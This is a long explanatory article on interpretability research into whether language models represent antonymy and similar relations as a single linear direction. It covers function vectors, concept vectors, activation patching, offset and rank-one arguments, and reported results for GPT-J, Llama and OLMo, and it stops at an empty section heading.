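# Function vectors and concept vectors in language models: do abstract concepts such as antonymy have one linear representation?

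## What it would mean for a model to represent antonymy in one way

Interpretability researchers compute function vectors and concept vectors from the internal activity of a large language model to find out how it represents a task such as giving the opposite of a word. They use both to study whether a model has one internal representation of an abstract relation like antonymy, or a different one for each language and prompt format in which the relation appears. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson studied this question for antonymy, translation, category membership, "previous" and "next" in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025). They ran a larger comparison, with seven relations and four models, in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026).

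Here is one antonym task in the three input formats that the 2026 paper compares, shortened and with simpler words:

| Input format | Prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | hot → cold, big → small, clean → | dirty |
| Open-ended French | chaud → froid, grand → petit, propre → | sale |
| Multiple choice | hot: (a) early (b) cold (c) rent (d) loud → (b); clean: (a) dirty (b) north (c) sell (d) awake → ( | a |

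The real prompts are longer. Open-ended prompts contain five solved examples before the query, and multiple-choice prompts contain three. The researchers draw the wrong options at random from the answers to other antonym questions.

The correct continuation is an English word in one row, a French word in another and a letter in the third, and the French row has no words in common with the other two. That leaves the relation as what the three prompts could have in common inside the model, and the question is whether anything in its activations corresponds to that relation in all three cases.

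None of the prompts contains the word "opposite". The model infers the task from the examples without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training), an ability called in-context learning. This makes antonymy convenient to study, because the relation has to come from the prompt. Without the examples, "clean →" could just as well be completed with a synonym or a translation.

### Where a relation could sit inside a transformer

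A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers then adds to that vector step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any one token position, the vector after layer ℓ is

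$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector after the previous layer. $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron, which processes each token position separately. Each $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of one attention head.

An attention head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then adds a correspondingly weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream at the current position. Information moves from one token to another only through attention heads, so they must carry anything like "these pairs are opposites" that travels from the examples to the end of the prompt. For that reason, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) confined its search to heads. The largest model in the study, Llama 2 70B, has 5,120 heads, with 64 in each of its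 80 layers.

The sum in the equation matters too. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the heads in a layer run independently and simply add up, so a researcher can take the outputs of five heads out of several thousand, sum them, and treat the result as a vector in its own right. (What later layers do with that vector need not be anything so simple.)

Most of these studies look only at the last token of the prompt. The model computes its prediction of the next token from the final vector at that position, so anything in the examples that affects the answer must have reached it. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also provides experimental support for looking there for a representation that the model can use. The study tested Google's Gemma 3 models on 14 simple tasks, including antonyms. Linear classifiers could identify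 the task from the activations at single tokens throughout the prompt. The researchers then copied activations into a prompt that had no examples, to see whether the model would perform the task. For most tasks, this worked well when the activation came from the last token, the colon just before the answer, and poorly when it came from the other formatting tokens they tried.

In the sample prompts from Opiełka and colleagues (2026), the open-ended version ends in a colon and the multiple-choice version ends in an opening bracket. Comparing the formats at the last token therefore also compares different tokens, so we should expect the vectors to differ somewhat even if the model represents antonymy the same way in both.

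### Measuring sameness

The usual measure of how alike two activation vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1.

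Two vectors can have a low cosine even when they share the same component for antonymy. Suppose that a model had only two dimensions, one for antonymy and one for format, with +1 for open-ended and −1 for multiple choice. An open-ended antonym prompt would give (1, 1) and a multiple-choice one (1, −1). The dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the cosine is 0, even though both vectors have the same value for antonymy.

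The cosine also depends on the units of the space. Stretching the first axis by a factor of three turns the same two vectors into (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Stretching the second axis instead gives a cosine of −0.8. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training does not fix these units at the final layer. One can stretch or skew the space of final-layer vectors and change the vectors for the output words to compensate, leaving every predicted probability the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which changes to the space leave them the same. Rotation and uniform rescaling preserve cosine, but unequal stretching and shifting the origin do not. Vectors within one trained model can still be compared because they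 share the same coordinates, but a cosine near 0 is weaker evidence against a shared representation than it looks.

### Invariance and equivariance

In their 2025 paper Opiełka and colleagues give "one representation" a formal definition. Let X be the set of all inputs that express a concept, and let T be a set of changes to those inputs, of language, layout or medium, that preserve the concept. A network f represents the concept invariantly if

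$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ in } T$$

If a model represents antonymy in one way, it should produce the same vector when the antonym prompt is translated into French or turned into a multiple-choice question. The paper compares this with image-recognition networks that represent a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

The definition needs a second condition, because a network that returned the same vector for every prompt would satisfy the equation but represent nothing. Vectors for antonym prompts must agree with each other and also differ from the vectors for synonyms or categories, and in practice researchers look for both. They also treat invariance as a matter of degree, since no two real prompts produce identical activations.

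Deciding which changes belong in T is harder. Translating the word pairs into French seems safe enough. Multiple choice is more doubtful, because the model also has to compare options and return a label, which Opiełka and colleagues (2026) acknowledge is extra computation. If the wrong options are drawn at random, the model could also choose the right answer by association, without representing oppositeness. Among "dirty, north, sell, awake", for example, only "dirty" has much to do with "clean". If a vector changes between the open-ended and the multiple-choice prompt, the model may represent antonymy in two ways, or the two prompts may not be quite the same task.

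Failing to be invariant is not the same as being disorderly. A representation is equivariant if a change of format changes it in a regular way:

$$f(t(x)) = \rho_t(f(x))$$

where the rule $\rho_t$ depends on the change of format and not on the particular prompt. In the two-dimensional model above, going from open-ended to multiple choice always flips the sign of the second coordinate, for antonyms and for everything else. The whole vector is equivariant and its first coordinate is invariant. A third possibility is that the model stores "antonym in French" and "antonym in multiple choice" as unrelated vectors, with no rule that leads from one to the other, and then neither description fits. The 2026 paper uses "equivariance" more loosely, for vectors whose effect on the output follows the format of the prompts they came from. That looser sense does not establish that a single rule $\rho_t$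 exists.

### Directions as representations

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives each concept its own vector and describes the network's internal state as the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present. Under this hypothesis, the state at the end of the French prompt would be the sum of an antonymy vector, a French vector and many others, and the same antonymy vector would appear in the English prompt.

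Park and colleagues distinguish three claims about what it means for a model to represent a concept linearly. The geometric claim is that differences between matched examples ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") all lie along one line. The measurement claim is that a linear formula applied to the activations recovers the concept. The intervention claim is that adding a vector to the activations changes that concept in the output and leaves others alone. They prove that the three are connected, but only for the final layer and for concepts that come in contrasting pairs. The proof does not cover attention heads in the middle of a network, so a relation there might satisfy the measurement claim but not the intervention claim, or the reverse.

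It is still an open question how far the linear representation hypothesis is true. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that many simply assume it. They distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak one, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version has known counterexamples. For example, some models represent the days of the week on a circle, which requires two dimensions rather than a single direction. Yao and colleagues note that this is still compatible with linearity in a broader sense, since a circle lies in a plane and a plane is a linear subspace. "One linear representation" can therefore mean one direction or one subspace of several dimensions, and the second is easier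 to satisfy.

The survey also gives a reason to be careful about negative results. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and tested whether it represented the board linearly. Linear classifiers distinguishing black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the researchers used "my piece" and "your piece" instead. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose pieces they were, which nobody had tested at first. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. Results from one set of heads and one set of prompts therefore cannot establish how language models in general represent antonymy.

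### The interest from analogy research

In psychology, Gentner (1983) argued in *Structure-Mapping* that an analogy carries relations from one domain to another, but not the attributes of the objects. In her arithmetic example, 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters. Similarly, hot:cold::big:small depends on opposition, and should not depend on the language of the words or the layout of the page.

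In a rival account, which Douglas Hofstadter developed with David Chalmers and Robert French, comparing two situations helps determine which features people represent in the first place, rather than happening only after they have represented both. A model whose representation of antonymy changed with the format would surprise someone who expected to find Gentner's kind of relation in it more than someone who expected Hofstadter's.

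Both Opiełka papers take as a motto the remark that "analogies are something like the functions of the mind", from *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019). Hill and colleagues illustrate this with the word "on". You can check whether a plate is on a table by looking at the space above the table, but the same check fails for a picture on a wall. They propose that people use a single concept of "on" in both cases, abstract enough to adapt to each. In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues read this as a prediction that antonymy should function identically in every format. That may be stricter than the original proposal, which allows the concept to adapt to its context.

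Hill and colleagues also found evidence linking the form of a representation to the ability to generalise. They trained small networks on visual puzzles in which a relation, such as a steady progression, had to carry over from one property to another, for example from the number of shapes to the colour of lines. When the wrong answer options in training were consistent with some other relation, the network reached 83 per cent accuracy on pairings of properties that were not in its training data, against 58 per cent after ordinary training. Its internal states also grouped more clearly by relation. The average distance between relations was 5.2, against 4.4 after ordinary training, but the spread was about 2 in both cases, so the internal difference was much less clear-cut than the difference in accuracy.

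Function vectors and concept vectors are two candidates for a reusable representation of a relation such as antonymy. Todd and colleagues introduced the function vector, which is the sum of the outputs of a small set of attention heads at the last token. They choose the heads whose outputs most raise the probability of the correct answer. The concept vector of Opiełka and colleagues is also a sum of head outputs at the last token, but they choose the heads whose outputs are most similar for prompts that share a relation and least similar for prompts that don't, regardless of the prompts' format.

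## What a single vector can and cannot encode about antonymy

The statement that a model represents antonymy linearly can mean three different things. Write $w$ for the vector of a word and $w'$ for the vector of its antonym:

- An offset is one vector $v$ that leads from any word to its antonym, so that $w' = w + v$.
- A linear map is one matrix $W$ that turns any word into its antonym, so that $w' = Ww$.
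- A task signal is one vector $t$ that carries no particular word. When it is present, the rest of the network, $F$, produces the antonym of whatever word it receives, so that $w' = F(w, t)$.

A function vector for antonymy is supposed to signal the task, but it is easy to mistake for an offset because researchers add it to the residual stream.

### Why no offset gives antonyms

Offsets became well known through older language models such as word2vec, which gave each word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Spain gave a result near the vector for Madrid, so the difference between Paris and France worked as a "capital of" offset.

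Todd and colleagues prove that antonymy cannot work in this way. If "small" is the opposite of "big", then "big" is also the opposite of "small", and a single offset would have to satisfy both

$$w + v = w' \quad \text{and} \quad w' + v = w$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $w + 2v = w$, so $v = 0$ and the two words have the same vector. One mutual pair is enough for the contradiction, so the argument holds even though some words have more than one antonym (the opposite of "old" can be "young" or "new").

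Suppose "big" sits at +1 on a line and "small" at −1. Adding an offset of −2 moves "big" to −1, which is correct, but moves "small" to −3, further from "big". Multiplying by −1 maps each word to the other. This is a reflection, which is a linear map. A reflection also works when the words have other content. If a second coordinate represents the topic, "big" could be (1, 1), "small" (−1, 1), "hot" (1, 2) and "cold" (−1, 2). A matrix that flips the sign of the first coordinate and keeps the second maps each of these words to its antonym.

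Perhaps the offset need not land exactly on the antonym, as long as the antonym beats the original word. Suppose the model outputs the word whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. For "small" to beat "big" in one direction and "big" to beat "small" in the other, we need

$$(w' - w)\cdot(w + v) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad (w - w')\cdot(w' + v) > 0$$

The left-hand sides add up to $-\lVert w - w' \rVert^2$, which is negative, so they cannot both be positive. (This version assumes that a word has the same vector as input and as output, which is not true of every model.)

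The proof extends to any task that returns to its starting point when repeated enough times. Adding a "next day" offset $v$ seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, so $7v = 0$ and $v$ must be zero. Todd and colleagues extracted a function vector for "next item" and added it to GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from 2021. Given only "Sunday", "December" or "z", GPT-J repeated its input. With the vector added, it answered "Monday", "January" and "a". A linear map could also take each day to the next if the days were placed on a circle, by rotating them a seventh of a turn.

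### How a constant vector can still trigger a reversal

Adding a function vector does make models produce antonyms, in both directions, although the vector is the same for every word. This is possible because later layers process the sum, and they are not linear. Take a state with two coordinates, $x$ for the word (+1 for "big", −1 for "small") and $t$ for the signal, which is normally 0. Let the next layer compute

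$$x' = x - 2\max(0,\, x + t - 1) + 2\max(0,\, -x + t - 1)$$

When $t = 0$, both max terms are zero and the word is unchanged. When $t = 1$, the formula reduces to $x' = -x$. Adding the constant vector (0, 1) therefore sends "big" to "small" and "small" to "big". A multilayer perceptron can compute functions of this kind. If the layer were linear in $x$ and $t$, adding (0, 1) would only shift every result by the same amount, and the proof that a constant offset cannot swap the two words would apply again.

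Todd and colleagues found evidence that trained models rely on processing after the vector is added. The residual stream carries anything added to it through to the end, so an offset on word vectors should still work in the last layers, but function vectors have almost no effect there. For the "next item" and "previous item" tasks, accuracy drops sharply when the vector is added about two-thirds of the way through the network. The timing alone doesn't show that the later processing is nonlinear, since a vector added late may arrive after the attention heads have finished fetching the query word. For antonymy, though, the proof shows that it is.

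Converting the antonym vector directly into word probabilities gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy" as the top words, which relate to reversal but are not answers to particular questions. A substitute vector that matched the 100 most probable words produced the right antonym 5 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for the original. A substitute that matched the whole vocabulary reached 40 per cent, so this test distinguishes a task signal from a boost to certain words much less clearly than the proof does.

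A function vector can be far simpler than the operation it triggers. A vector in GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 numbers, while a matrix that maps one such vector to another has nearly 17 million. The function vector only has to select the operation, because the model's weights can store the knowledge that "dirty" is the opposite of "clean". A working function vector for antonymy is therefore no evidence that words and their antonyms are linearly related.

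### The conjecture that a task vector is one blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a single vector is more limited than this. Their task vector is the whole hidden state at the last arrow of a prompt such as "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", rather than a sum of selected heads' outputs. They substitute it for the state at the arrow in a new prompt with no examples, such as "big →". Their linear combination conjecture is that the transplanted state acts as a single worked example that combines all the examples in the original prompt.

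They derive this for simplified transformers that learn linear regression. Each prompt has a hidden matrix $W$ and gives examples $x_i$ with answers $y_i = Wx_i$, and the network must predict the answer for a new $x$. In the simplest case, one attention layer can estimate the matrix from the examples, up to a scaling factor, as

$$\hat{W} = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

and apply it to the query. Dong and colleagues add arrow tokens between inputs and answers. They show that training can then lead to a network whose state at an arrow is a weighted sum of the examples, with an input part $\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and an answer part $\bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. In a prompt with no other examples, this blend is all that the network has to work with, and the sum shrinks to one term:

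$$\hat{W} = \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^\top, \quad \text{so} \quad \hat{W}x = (\bar{x}\cdot x)\,\bar{y}$$

Such a matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie on a single line. Here every prediction is a multiple of $\bar{y}$, and the query can change only the prediction's length and sign.

Suppose a rank-one map swaps two words, taking vector $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$. Both vectors are outputs of the map, so they lie on the same line and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. The map multiplies everything on that line by $c$, so it takes $y$ to $c^2x$. This must equal $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A rank-one map can therefore swap two words only if their vectors are identical or exact opposites.

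To test this on a real model, Dong and colleagues mixed tasks with their reverses. In "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", for example, the model has to change the case of whatever letter it receives. The table gives some of their results for Meta's Llama-7B. Each cell shows the accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, then the accuracy with the task vector and no examples.

| Task | Forward (%) | Reverse (%) | Both directions mixed (%) |
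|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English to French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| Present to gerund | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Present to past | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
| Singular to plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100 / 98 |
| Antonym | – | – | 83 / 73 |

The vector does well on mixed directions only for copying and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues explain as the identical and opposite cases of their proof. Its clearest failure is changing case. The model makes no mistakes when given examples, while the vector tends to produce the right letter but gets its case right only about half the time. Most of the other comparisons are less clear, because mixing the directions also makes the model do worse when given examples. For present and past tense, its score falls from 98 to 52 per cent.

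The antonym result fits the theory less well than it seems to, because the proof covers only one pair of words. A rank-one map that takes "big" to "small" cannot also take "hot" to "cold" unless "small" and "cold" lie on the same line. Negating every word's vector requires a full-rank matrix, as does copying every possible vector. "Big" and "small" also seem unlikely to have opposite vectors, since both are adjectives about size and fit into many of the same sentences.

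The same problem affects ordinary one-way tasks. If all the outputs lay on one line, the vector could hardly produce most of the 26 capital letters, yet it reaches 91 per cent. A rank-one map also could not step through the seven days of the week. Each step would multiply the day's vector by a real number $c$, and returning to the same day after seven steps requires $c^7 = 1$. That leaves only $c = 1$, which would make Monday equal Tuesday. The vector's effect in Llama-7B must therefore go beyond what a rank-one map could produce. Dong and colleagues transplanted vectors in their simplified networks only for regression problems whose true matrix had rank one, so the difficulty did not come up. They acknowledge that simplified networks and synthetic tasks may not capture the complexity of real models.

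The failures on mixed directions also have a simpler explanation, which is that the vector comes from an arrow that follows a query. If the original prompt ended in "D →", the state at that arrow might already contain the instruction "make it lower case", which would be wrong for a new query of "e". Transplants would then succeed about half the time. Antonymy would not have this problem, because "give the opposite" is the right instruction for both "happy" and "sad". One could test this by sorting the transplants by whether the old and new queries go in the same direction. Accuracy should be high when the directions match and low when they don't. If the vector were purely a blend of the examples, accuracy would be the same in both cases.

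The idea of a blended example could hold even if the rank-one argument fails, because some of the evidence for it doesn't depend on rank. Dong and colleagues traced which tokens influence which inside a language model and found that the last arrow draws on the answers of all the examples at layer 12, just before the layer where transplanting works best. But the vector is not equivalent to an ordinary example. In Llama-13B, it nearly matched one real example on factual knowledge (69 against 70 per cent) and did much better on translation (74 against 58) and on linguistic tasks, which include antonyms (85 against 56).

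The antonym result and the mixed tasks show that a vector extracted from one position can fail on a task that the model performs perfectly from examples. Neither shows that antonyms must have opposite vectors for a single vector to represent antonymy.

### Which relations a linear map can decode

Whether a real model's answers follow from a linear map is a separate question. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, investigated it for 47 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. They took the vector $s$ for "Miles Davis" from a middle layer and the final vector $o$ from which the model predicts "trumpet", and asked whether one formula could replace everything in between for all musicians:

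$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ is the average, over eight examples, of the derivative of $o$ with respect to $s$, and was not trained to give the right answers. It measures how the model's output responds to small changes in its representation of the subject. The scaling factor $\beta$ corrects a tendency to underestimate that response.

In GPT-J, the formula gave the same first token as the model for more than 60 per cent of subjects in almost half of the relations. It failed on others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the cases that the model answered correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain these failures. They also tried an offset alone, which did poorly. The proof against offsets doesn't cover one-way relations like "plays the instrument", so this result is separate evidence that models need more than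 an offset even where one would be logically possible.

They also tested the formula in reverse, inverting $W$ to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) used the success rate of such edits to investigate why some relations are linear and others are not. The paper compared this rate with how often the subject and object of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occur together in the training data. Across 25 factual relations in the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the correlation was 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 with that of the object.

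Success rates were consistently above 90 per cent once the pairs in a relation had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether a model reached its threshold early or late in training made little difference. Some relations became linear below the threshold. A correlation across three models also cannot show that frequency is the cause.

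Merullo and colleagues did not test antonymy because they left out non-factual relations, whose meaningful occurrences are harder to count. "Hot" and "cold" surely appear together more than 4,000 times in two trillion tokens. If the pattern carried over to antonyms, we should expect a good linear map for common pairs and a worse one for rare pairs. Opiełka and colleagues (2026) suggest that frequency may also explain why models represent some of the seven relations they studied more consistently than others, but they do not test this.

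### One vector per function

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, offer a theory of how training could produce a single vector for each task. They start from an earlier finding that models answer some factual prompts, such as "Japan Tokyo France Paris China", by adding a "capital of" vector to a representation of the query. In their model, each task $k$ has a vector $a_k$, perpendicular to those of all other tasks, and a second vector $b_k$ distinguishes the individual items. Leaving out noise and unrelated meanings, a query and its answer are

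$$x = 0.1\,a_k \pm b_k \quad \text{and} \quad y = a_k \pm b_k$$

with the same sign in both. Adding $a_k$ to the query gives $1.1\,a_k \pm b_k$, which is close enough to the answer for the model to choose it.

Bu and colleagues prove that a small transformer can learn to extract $a_k$ from the examples if it trains on sentences containing a question and its answer. When it trains on bare word pairs, item vectors contaminate the result, and in their simulation the error rate stayed at about 20 per cent.

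This theory treats the task vector as an offset, so it cannot describe antonymy. It requires queries to contain little of $a_k$ and answers to contain a lot, but "small" would have to do both because it is the answer to "big" and also a query. Bu and colleagues limit their claims to factual recall with one-token answers.

The theory predicts that a network trained on questions and answers will extract approximately the same $a_k$ whether the test prompt contains bare word pairs or full questions. In the theory, the vectors for filler words are perpendicular to $a_k$, and the network learns to ignore them. Opiełka and colleagues reply that the theory is incomplete, because the function vectors they extracted for the same relation in different input formats are nearly perpendicular. They propose replacing $a(f)$, one vector for each function $f$, with $a(f, \varphi)$, which also depends on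 the format $\varphi$.

Part of this disagreement depends on what counts as a function. If a function is a list of inputs and outputs, then "clean → dirty" and "propre → sale" belong to different functions, and Bu and colleagues would expect one vector for each. The objection applies only if antonymy is the same function in both languages. Even then, $a(f, \varphi)$ could be the sum of an antonymy vector and a format vector, since nearly perpendicular vectors can still share a component. In that case, changing the format from English to French should shift the vectors for antonyms and synonyms by the same amount. If the shifts differ, the format changes how the model encodes the relation.

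## Causal evidence: how function vectors are found by activation patching

In a crude first test in 2023, Todd and colleagues ran GPT-J on a set of antonym prompts and averaged its residual stream at the last token after layer 12. They then added this average at the same layer while the model processed a new word with no examples. GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time, so something in the average must specify the task. But the residual stream contains the results of everything the model has computed up to that layer. To find which attention heads supply the useful part, they used activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of the model with one saved from another run.

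### From prompts to a function vector

For each task $t$, the researchers collect a set $P_t$ of prompts, each with ten solved examples and a query. They keep only prompts for which the model ranks the correct answer first. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they record the output $a_{\ell j}(p)$ at the last token of each prompt $p$ and take the average, over 100 prompts in this study:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

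The prompts contain different words, so averaging mostly removes whatever is specific to "hot" or "clean" and keeps what the prompts share, which includes the relation but also the language and the layout.

Next they need prompts from which the model can't infer the relation. Todd and colleagues shuffle the answers, while Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson replace the example inputs in both of their papers:

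| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Clean | hot → cold, big → small, wet → dry, clean → |
| Answers shuffled | hot → dry, big → cold, wet → small, clean → |
| Inputs replaced | house → cold, eagle → small, river → dry, clean → |

Neither method removes all the information about the task. If the answers are French words, for example, the model can still use them to predict that the next answer is in French. With shuffled answers, GPT-J answered 39 per cent of queries correctly on average across six tasks.

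The researchers then run the model on a corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$, replace the output of a single head at the last token with that head's average from the clean prompts, and let the later layers continue as usual. The causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

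Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after the prompt $\tilde{p}$. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean over the corrupted prompts $\tilde{P}_t$ for each task, and then over the set $T$ of tasks:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{|\tilde{P}_t|} \sum_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})$$

GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues used 18 tasks with 25 corrupted prompts each, which makes 201,600 patched runs. Here is a much smaller calculation with two heads, two tasks and invented probabilities:

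| Task and query | Corrupted prompt | Head A patched | CIE of A | Head B patched | CIE of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym: clean → dirty | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Antonym: early → late | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| French: house → maison | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| French: dog → chien | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Head A has a mean effect of 0.05 on antonyms and 0.02 on translation, so its AIE is 0.035. Head B has mean effects of 0.06 and 0 on the same tasks, so its AIE is 0.03. Head A ranks higher even though head B has a larger effect on antonyms, because the AIE averages across tasks and tends to be higher for heads that help with many of them.

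Finally, the researchers take the set $A$ of heads with the highest AIE and add up their average outputs for the task. This sum is the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The heads in $A$ are the same for every task, and only their averages differ. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads for GPT-J and 100 for Llama 2 70B, about 2 per cent of the heads in each model. In GPT-J, adding more heads brought little improvement on most tasks. These heads lie mostly in the early-middle or middle layers and attend most strongly to the answers in the examples. None of them has a large effect alone, and the highest AIE was about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B.

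### What happens when the vector is added

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors by adding them to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled answers: before / after (%) | No examples: before / after (%) |
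|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 / 90.8 | 5.5 / 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 / 90.7 | 6.7 / 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 / 96.5 | 8.2 / 83.8 |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten real examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector restores. Including the other queries made little difference. The choice of heads matters a good deal, since adding the average of the whole residual stream to GPT-J, as in the first test, gave only 9.5 per cent without examples. On 34 further tasks, also without examples, the function vectors reached 46 per cent in GPT-J and 74 per cent in Llama 2 70B. A few hardly worked in GPT-J, including the one for synonyms.

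The method sums the outputs of heads from different layers and adds the result at a single layer. For example, one of the ten heads used in GPT-J is in layer 24, but its output is added at layer 9. Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's output at its own layer. This worked about as well for most tasks, but worse for translation into French and better for the past tense. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector began to lose its effect when added after about layer 48 of 80.

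They also tested whether the vectors depend on the layout of the prompts they come from. They extracted the vectors from prompts with "Q:" and "A:" labels and added them to prompts in 20 other templates, such as "Input: … Output: …". Over the same six tasks, this raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6 to 40 per cent on prompts without examples, and from 32 to 76 per cent on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. Results varied considerably between templates.

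The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues counted how often the right antonym appeared in the next five tokens:

| Sentence to complete | GPT-J (%) | With antonym vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5 | 55.2 |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3 | 67.7 |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0 | 61.1 |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4 | 52.7 |

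The last row is the most striking because the sentence calls for a synonym of "heal", but with the vector added, GPT-J gave the antonym "injure".

Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors are robust to the form of the input, based on tests with English word pairs and sentences. Their 20 templates vary the labels and punctuation around the word pairs but keep an open-ended layout. None of these tests used vectors extracted from French or multiple-choice prompts, where later authors found much weaker transfer.

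In these experiments the vector also did more than make a fixed list of words more likely. Adding the antonym vector after "static" raised the log probability of "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic" by about 4 each, among the largest increases. "Counterpart", one of the top words when the vector is decoded directly, rose by only 0.4. Substitute vectors built from the decoded words gave a different pattern for capital cities than for antonyms. Accuracy on capital cities fell from 83 to 58 per cent when the substitute matched the top 100 words, and to 29 per cent when it matched the entire vocabulary.

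### Adding and subtracting functions

If a function vector is a sum of independent parts, it should be possible to take one part out and put another in. Todd and colleagues tried this with tasks on lists of words. To make a vector for "give the opposite of the last word", they combined three others:

$$v_{\text{last-antonym}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-antonym}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

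Subtracting the vector for "copy the first word" from the vector for "give the opposite of the first word" should leave the change from copying to antonymy. Adding that difference to the vector for "copy the last word" should then produce a vector for "give the opposite of the last word". The table compares accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, with a vector extracted directly from last-word prompts, and with the composed vector.

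| Task | Model | Ten examples (%) | Extracted vector (%) | Composed vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the last word | GPT-J | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 53 | 26 | 17 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 67 | 43 | 47 |
| Capital of the last country | GPT-J | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 86 | 73 | 37 |
| | Llama 2 70B | 81 | 91 | 94 |

Composition for antonyms is weak in GPT-J, which is also poor at this task when given examples. In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector does slightly better than the extracted one, so the part for antonymy seems to transfer from the first word to the last. The 13B results fit this explanation less well because composition lowers accuracy on both tasks. Together, the results give some support to the idea that a function vector contains separable parts, but they don't show that this is generally true.

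### Transplanting the whole state

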